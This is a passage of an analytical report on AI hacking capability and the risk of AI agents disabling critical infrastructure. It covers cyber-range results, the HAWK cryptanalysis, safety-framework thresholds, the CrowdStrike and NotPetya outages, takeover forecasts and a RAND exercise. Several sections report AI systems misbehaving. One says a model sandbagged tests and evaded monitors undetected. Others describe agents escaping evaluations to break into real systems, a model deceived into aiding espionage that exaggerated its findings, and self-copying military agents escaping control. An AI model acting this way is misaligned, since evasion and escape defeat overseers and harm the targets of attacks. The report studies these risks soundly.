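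The number of fixes that software suppliers publish is indirect evidence of how many flaws AI is finding. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on this. He said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, and said its developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. He also said that AI had made it possible to discover, on a huge scale, weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long, but had not created new ways to attack. By his account, AI's advantage is mostly that it finds more flaws and finds them faster.

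### Turning a flaw into access

Many flaws only crash a program. To get access, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not permit. ExploitBench tests whether AI agents can write exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component. The agent receives a description of each flaw and its official fix, and earns credit for each stage it reaches toward running code of its choice.

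Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting, but it got full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded, so some attempts may have failed. OpenAI also suspects that the model's memory of past flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then broke in using a different one it recalled from the past.

To check whether Astra was relying on memory, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws that became public after the period covered by the model's training. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and that it discovered and used two zero-days while doing so. Memory therefore explains only part of its skill.

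Another OpenAI test is closer to the case of an AI acting on its own. Its 22 challenges are built on the kinds of software that companies use to confine an agent or filter its connections. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its own systems have further layers around such software, which an agent would still have to get through.

### Moving through a network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can watch an attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges. Each doubling of the computing power a model used during an attack led to roughly the same additional progress, and AISI found no point at which this stopped.

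AISI has since built harder ranges because models solved the old ones.

| Range | Design | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | May: Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | May: Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security and no planted way in | December: GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

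AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the designers tried to leave no weak path into the Zero Energy network, whereas they had deliberately left one in The Last Ones. The models found routes the designers had not intended. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

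GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence of expert-level skill at a very low price, but they don't establish superhuman skill. The sample is small, comes from one network, and is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. A setup error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). And companies hire human specialists who can break into well-run networks too. To establish superhuman skill, AISI would need to test the best human teams on the same network.

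AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new rate of progress.

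### Staying unnoticed

The evidence for superhuman ability is much weaker for stealth. In 22 narrower exercises, Irregular found that Astra succeeded 100% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion.

Cyber ranges have been a poor test of stealth. In July 2026 AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but Thesis9 notes that it still had no security team watching, so an agent there doesn't need to avoid notice. In a company with round-the-clock monitoring, a 15-hour attack gives the defenders 15 hours to notice it and disconnect the machines involved. Stealth matters less against the many organisations without such monitoring.

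An AI acting on its own would also have to hide from its developer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The evasion results show only capability, since the researchers had asked for it, but they weaken the assumption that a developer could always read an agent's plans in its chain of thought.

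### Attacking many targets at once

Attacks by AI agents are cheap enough to run in large numbers. At the median price of a Zero Energy run, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups and any government could afford. A route into one network may not exist in the next, but an agent can investigate each network afresh. The more important limits are the supply of computing power and the model's provider, which can detect an attack and close the account behind it.

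That second limit disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that these models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If Epoch AI's figure holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in about March or April 2027. AISI has cautioned against such projections, because the past gap doesn't show whether open-weight developers can reproduce recent jumps in capability.

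### HAWK and the word "superhuman"

The clearest candidate for superhuman skill comes from cryptography, where AI helped find a weakness in HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message came from its sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years.

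Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would make an attack 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) times easier. Nobody was using HAWK in a working product, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

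Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to develop and verify the attack, with several agents working together. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that people mainly managed the project and checked computations, rather than contributing expertise in cryptography.

The human role was probably larger than that description suggests. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces some of the instructions that Anthropic's researchers typed, at least some of them from a companion project on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The researchers complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", refused to let the model switch to easier targets, and insisted on a result worth publishing. The model seems to have supplied the mathematics but relied on the researchers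 for much of the ambition. An AI acting alone would have to supply both, although the agents at Hugging Face were persistent.

Mythos Preview was superhuman in the sense that it found something the experts reviewing HAWK had missed. But nobody knows how many hours those experts had spent on HAWK, and they had other candidates to examine. People have also broken such candidates before; The Quantum Insider mentions one that researchers broke in about an hour with a laptop. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) found the HAWK and AES results very different in quality, which is a reason not to judge the model by its best result. A fair comparison would count the schemes it failed to break.

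Another reason not to generalise from HAWK to hacking is that AI systems do unusually well when the target is fixed and a program can check whether an attack works. These conditions hold for a cryptographic scheme but not for a live network, where defenders can notice an attack and change the system partway through.

### The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that say which capabilities require extra precautions. OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity is called Critical, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

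- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal to work from.

OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating for the two Astra models.

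The evidence that the threshold has been crossed is good but not conclusive. The condition about zero-days requires "many" targets, but the evidence covers only a browser and an operating system, and neither resembles the control system of a power station. Irregular also saw no fully hardened target compromised, which counts against that condition. Zero Energy is better evidence for the condition about complete attacks, because the agents had to find their own way through a well-protected network, although the network was simulated and nobody was defending it. Treating the threshold as crossed was still sensible, because wrongly assuming that a model falls short of it could lead to great harm.

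A Critical rating requires OpenAI to guard against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI warns that a model that doesn't fail in tests may still fail elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

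Anthropic's standard is less exact. In early 2026, its system cards still noted that its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. That April, it released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and suppliers of critical software, and in June it wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of its current models, Anthropic called the two models' cyber capabilities the strongest of any it had released. In the same card, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in hacking tests.

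### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions per campaign.

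Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could verify. Even if the account is accurate, this was a case of misuse, because people chose the targets and wanted the secrets. It is still relevant to AIs acting on their own because it shows how little of the work needed a person, even with models far weaker than those of late 2026.

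A year later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, often by combining legitimate security-testing software with inexpensive open-weight models. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already have obtained.

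Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two statements are probably compatible, since attackers who can get in through old weaknesses that victims never fixed have little need for new ones. The agents that escaped from tests during the summer behaved similarly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The number of break-ins may therefore depend less on the skills that benchmarks measure than on the state of ordinary security, though those skills matter more against well-protected targets, where basic means fail.

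On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical, previously unknown flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early, and several organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation.

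These were the kind of serious flaws in widely used software that the hacking scenario requires. They did not lead to disaster, at least in the first days. Researchers found them before attackers were known to have used them, and large organisations reacted quickly. This one case offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who had found the same flaws first would not have reported them.

### Do the same tools help defenders as much?

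Any AI system that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner. Defenders also have advantages that attackers lack, such as their own source code, permission to test their own systems, and early access to the best models under schemes like Anthropic's. In November, OpenAI released a model for defenders, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained both to find exploitable flaws and to develop fixes. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test copy of AISI's research platform for setup errors, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones.

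Well-maintained software may eventually become much safer as its maintainers use AI models to find and fix flaws. It contains a limited number of flaws at any moment, and each fix leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. New code brings new flaws, but developers can use the same models to check it before release. If every software team had the best models and every user installed updates immediately, defenders would probably have the advantage over attackers.

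However, users don't install updates immediately, and an attacker can keep exploiting a flaw until the system's owner installs the fix. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes, but an organisation still has to test an update, arrange a restart, and perhaps get permission to interrupt a service. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a hospital would harm itself if its defensive agent crashed a server, while an attacker whose agent did the same would lose little.

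A published fix can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn fixes to a popular browser into working exploits before users had received the update, which it did for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. After AISI's December result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations would find that pace very difficult.

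The defenders' head start also depends on who the attacker is. If criminals rely on open-weight models that trail the best available ones by six or seven months, everyone else has that long to search their own software for flaws with a better model. Defenders have no such head start if the attacker is an AI company's own unreleased model, as it mostly was at Hugging Face. When an AI acts on its own, the defence therefore has to come mainly from its developer, through containment and monitoring, or from security measures that hold regardless of the attacker's skill.

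Some equipment cannot receive fixes because its manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or because it is too old to run newer software. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover and exploit long-standing weaknesses. Better ways of finding flaws in equipment that cannot receive fixes help attackers far more than owners, who can only replace it, disconnect it, or put some other protection in front of it. All of these options cost money and take time, and AI does little to speed up replacing a pump controller or a hospital scanner.

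## From break-ins to the loss of critical infrastructure

An attacker who breaks into a water company's office network can read its email and its invoices while the pumps go on running. Even an attacker who stops the pumps has not caused a catastrophe if the staff restart them that evening. For the hacking scenario to end in deaths on a national scale, four more things have to happen after the break-ins:

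- The AI disables many essential services at about the same time.
- The failures spread to services that it did not attack.
- Recovery is slow, or the AI blocks it.
- The loss lasts long enough to kill large numbers of people.

Services can fail together in two ways. In a common-mode failure, one defect in something they share stops them all, as when a thousand hospitals run the same faulty program. In a cascading failure, the loss of one system brings down the next. When a power line shuts off, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and shut off too. If this causes a long blackout, mobile phone masts drain their batteries, petrol stations cannot pump fuel, and repair crews have trouble calling one another or driving to work.

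Common-mode failures and cascades need different remedies. A backup computer is little use against a common-mode failure if it runs the same defective program. Operators need spare capacity and places where they can cut the network into independent parts to guard against a cascade.

### Power cuts in Ukraine, and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. The hackers also tried to hinder repairs, but power was back within about six hours because staff drove to the substations and operated the switches by hand. The companies' control computers took much longer to fix. On 17 December 2016, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

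These attacks prove that hackers can cut off electricity by breaking into computers. They are poor evidence that recovery would be slow, since each blackout ended the same day. They also took a lot of human effort, including months of preparation for the 2015 attack on three companies. AI could reduce that effort considerably, but it would not have stopped the crews from using the manual switches.

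NotPetya, a malicious program that spread by itself, did far more damage. It struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and within hours disabled computers around the world, including those of the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Meanwhile, its staff handled cargo by hand, and its chairman later said volume fell by only 20%.

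In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) put the combined cost of NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program from 2017, at more than $14 billion. They point out that both programs were tiny and could not adapt to what they encountered. The United States and Britain blame the Russian government for NotPetya, which also hit companies in Russia. Widespread damage therefore doesn't require an intelligent attacker, or even one that stays in control of its weapon. Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent might also respond when companies begin to rebuild.

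### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest example of common-mode failure was an accident. CrowdStrike is an American company whose software monitors its customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

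The CrowdStrike outage had large effects because so many of the company's customers run critical services. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, calls it potentially one of the largest computer outages in history, and mentions grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. An attacker who wanted the same effect would need to disable only 1% of the world's computers, if critical services depended on them.

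Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimates in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, followed by banks and airlines. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) adds that the outage disrupted one in four of the 500, including every airline on the list and about three-quarters of the top healthcare companies and banks. The roughly 125 affected companies lost an average of $43.6 million each, which is consistent with the estimated total.

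The $5.4 billion works out to about $635 for each of the 8.5 million devices. The true figure was higher because the estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies and public bodies.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. A computer that crashes whenever it starts cannot download a correction, so in most cases someone had to go to it. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT*, a technician had to restart each device manually in a special mode and remove the defective file. Microsoft offered a repair tool on a USB drive, but the technician still had to plug it into each machine in turn. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key, according to Microsoft's *KB5042429*. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours,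 or about a year of work for a thousand people.

Thousands of organisations could do this work at the same time, and by 25 July, six days after the update, more than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* gives about 99% for 29 July. That share normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete after ten days.

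#### What it would take to keep systems down

In the hacking scenario, an AI disables systems again as fast as engineers restore them. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose engineers repair a fraction *r* of the broken machines each day while an attacker disables a fraction *a* of the working ones. The share of machines out of action then settles at *a*/(*a* + *r*), where the number disabled each day equals the number repaired.

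Judging by CrowdStrike's figures, technicians repaired very roughly 40% of the machines that were still down each day. At that rate, an attacker would have to disable 40% of the working machines every day to keep half of all machines down, and more than 4% every day to keep a tenth down. The attacker would also need new ways in, because owners normally close the old one when they repair a machine.

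But the 40% reflects favourable conditions. The failure had a single known cause, the supplier published instructions, nobody was working against the technicians, and they had electricity, telephones and fuel. In the worst case, a cascade of failures would take those services away, so *r* would fall and a much weaker attacker could keep the same share of machines out of action.

### The outages of November 2026

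Not every large outage is an attack, as a run of failures in November 2026 showed. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and other workplace services, worldwide | Failure during a server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
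| 13 November | US air travel, with a nationwide halt to departures of more than four hours | Malfunction in the aviation authority's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | Internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

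Social media users traded conspiracy theories about the timing of the outages. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were connected or deliberate. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own downtime.

AI played an indirect part in one of them. Researchers had used AI to find flaws in PHP, and organisations everywhere had hurried to install October's fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. So a defensive use of AI can contribute to an outage without any attack.

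In the same period, someone did breach an unclassified system at the CIA, and Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, mentions a cybersecurity incident at the Department of Agriculture. Neither explains the outages. In a real emergency, investigators would have to separate the effects of the attack from the same mixture of bugs, maintenance errors and unrelated break-ins.

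Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages scary because they weren't attacks. That is reasonable, because an attacker could exploit the same dependence on a few suppliers that makes accidents so disruptive. The outages are evidence that these systems are fragile, but engineers fixed the individual failures quickly, which is equally good evidence that the systems can recover.

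### The FBI's warning

Attackers are using AI against critical infrastructure, though so far under human direction. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. As Skinner explains, an executive order from the Trump administration directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not imply that the AI has superhuman skill.

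Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. The FBI describes tools that speed up an intrusion from the first survey of a target to the theft of data. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI names no victims and gives no count.

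The warning is good evidence that attackers using AI are trying to get into the kinds of organisations the scenario requires, but weak evidence for the later steps, because stealing a power company's data does not cut off the power. These are also cases of people misusing AI, so they provide little evidence of what an AI would do unprompted.

### How long an outage has to last to kill many people

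None of the cases so far caused deaths on a large scale, mainly because they were short. Hospitals have generators, water towers hold a reserve, and most households have some food. The danger grows as these run out, so a month without power is far worse than thirty separate days without it.

Natural disasters give some idea of how much worse it could be. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 more deaths than normal by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population of about 3.3 million. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths.

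This comparison could overstate or understate the deaths from a cyberattack. The storm itself killed some of those people, and it damaged roads and houses that a cyberattack would leave intact. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from the mainland, whereas a whole country would have to rely on help from abroad. The figure suggests that a months-long national blackout would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but that most of the population would survive. Anything near extinction would require an outage that lasted much longer, or one that covered the world so that nobody could send help.

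### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents with a persistent botnet could take over the internet within 6–12 months. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over and can command as a group. He estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

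The first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown the kind of misalignment that would make more capable systems dangerous.

At $200 billion, the low end of his range, the damage would be 20 times that of NotPetya. It would be a severe economic shock, but it would not necessarily kill many people. Amodei did not describe how the takeover would proceed or how he arrived at his dates and damage figures. He used the forecast to argue that the whole industry should slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down. Altman did not endorse the forecast in the post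 that Franzen quotes.

#### Replies from security researchers

The forecast met with considerable scepticism. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She first wants to know what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea "far-fetched" and complains that anyone can invent such a plot if they don't have to show the steps from concept to reality.

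Dhamani's question matters because the word covers very different things. Controlling most of the world's devices would be extraordinarily hard, but disrupting most of its large organisations might take far less. CrowdStrike did that by accident through under 1% of Windows machines. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

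There is some evidence that agents target shared suppliers. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public store of ready-made software for programmers, in May 2026. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. Sabin mentions that researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a program that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything. In that case, people had asked for the program, and it targeted a messaging app rather than critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

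Another objection concerns computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs small programs on other people's machines. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and hardware, so it depends on either a provider that can cut it off or somebody who pays for the computing, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In the Associated Press story that quotes Misra, John Thickstun of Cornell University says that the most capable models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them. He therefore finds it unrealistic that a model would keep reappearing in new places as fast as people shut it down.

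This is the best of the objections, because it rests on something the AI would need and people can control. But it depends on somebody noticing what the AI is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own hardware, and the company did not connect them with the break-in until nine days after they got in. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, says in the same story that an AI could instead rent computing from an outside provider, which might not know its customer was an AI. That would make the AI harder to stop, but not impossible, because renting would leave records and bills.

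On balance, the literal forecast goes well beyond the published evidence. It is much easier to defend a weaker claim, that a swarm of agents could cause disruption on the scale of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage by late 2027. This is because the models of December 2026 can already break into a well-protected test network without help, and neither of those events needed AI.

### Military AI agents that escape control

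Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, consider a different kind of AI that might come to attack infrastructure, which they call military AI cyber agents. These are autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state. Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers who worry about losing control of AI overlook these agents because they usually assume a superintelligence and leave vague how control would be lost. They argue that researchers who study military AI overlook the agents too, because they concentrate on physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition.

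Their argument begins with governments, many of which already threaten one another's infrastructure because the prospect of civilian suffering gives them leverage. An autonomous weapon would also let a state retaliate after an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the network, which might appeal especially to countries without nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy such weapons before testing them properly.

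A weapon of this kind could get out of control if its deployment went wrong or it escaped during development. If it could copy itself to many places, and the copies could restore one another, defenders would have to find every copy to be sure it was gone. Dubber and Lazar think eliminating it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The argument explains why an AI system might attack infrastructure, which the usual scenario leaves unclear. A system trained to get good test scores has no obvious reason to shut down a water supply, but a weapon built to attack water supplies could do so by choosing the wrong target or failing to stop. This scenario resembles Steinhardt's vignette about a government's self-copying software, and NotPetya, a state's cyber weapon, has already spread far beyond its target. Such an attack would be partly misuse, because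 a government intended to harm someone, and partly loss of control.

Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed such a weapon. In 2025 they judged that specialised AI tools could handle nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at deciding independently how to achieve the final objective. That reservation is less convincing now that agents have completed whole attacks on the Zero Energy test network.

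They also answer three objections:

- **Autonomous systems are too fragile.** Computer networks follow precise rules, so an agent there has less to misinterpret than a robot in a street. Even simple programs such as NotPetya did enormous damage.
- **A large AI model would be too conspicuous.** Thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-funded organisations without timely detection.
- **States could agree on a ban.** Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors could hardly verify that a state had none. Code also spreads more easily than nuclear material.

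The first answer is partly convincing, but industrial equipment is less uniform than network traffic. The second shows that large transfers can escape notice, but hiding the hardware and electricity needed to run a large model for months is harder. Dubber and Lazar conceded that a model spread over distant machines would face delays and limited bandwidth, but they expected engineers to overcome this within a few years, particularly with a state's resources. Their paper is much stronger on why such a weapon would be hard to remove than on how many services it could disable at once, or for how long.

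### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Even a recoverable attack could become a catastrophe if governments responded badly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

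In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents, which did not communicate, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories for no known reason.

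The players' main difficulty was that the right response depended on who had attacked. They would consider an attack by China an act of war and want to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, but found steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

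Several other questions remained open:

- Which systems should the government shut down, and could it shut them down at all? Private companies own most of them, and many robots come from abroad.
- How much harm would an emergency shutdown itself do to the economy and the public?
- How could anyone counterattack? Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.
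- Should citizens destroy machines that might be dangerous? Some players favoured a form of civil defence, and others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise isn't evidence that such an attack is likely or possible, because RAND's designers assumed that it had succeeded. Two-hour discussions also can't show how a government would perform with its full staff and real intelligence, but they do identify a plausible cause of delay. Many players thought that if the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible without advance preparation.

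OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work at Hugging Face, which suggests that the uncertainty over who was responsible was realistic. The company had detailed records of those agents and let outside investigators study them, but a hostile state would give investigators less help.

### Isolation, variety and practised repair

The broadest objection to the scenario is that hackers cannot reach the equipment that matters. The Daily Wire opinion piece *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* argues that breaking into a website is very different from hacking infrastructure, because most critical infrastructure in the United States has an "air gap", meaning it is physically separated from the internet. Where the separation is real, it is a formidable obstacle because it removes the attacker's greatest advantage, the ability to try thousands of targets from a distance with little effort.

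The piece overstates how far isolation protects infrastructure. Hackers were able to reach the Ukrainian power companies' controls, and the Stuxnet program damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010 although the site was not connected to the internet. Hospitals, banks and telephone companies cannot cut themselves off, because exchanging information is much of what they do. Isolated systems also need software from outside. The classified NSA network that failed in November went down during maintenance, with no intruder involved. Isolation is a good defence for certain machines, such as the controls of a nuclear reactor, but it cannot be assumed for infrastructure in general.

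Differences between systems also offer protection. Two power stations may have different equipment, software and wiring, so an attacker who has learned to attack one must start again with the next. The CrowdStrike failure is evidence for this objection as well as for the scenario, because more than 99% of Windows machines kept working. Parametrix found that software and IT companies other than Microsoft suffered less, and recommended that insurers spread their risks across industries that rely on different service providers.

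AI weakens this protection by making it easy to study each target separately, but does not remove it. Attacking each additional design still takes time and computing power, and gives defenders another chance to notice. It may be hard to tell in advance how much variety there is. Before July 2024, for example, few passengers would have guessed that competing airlines depended on the same security program.

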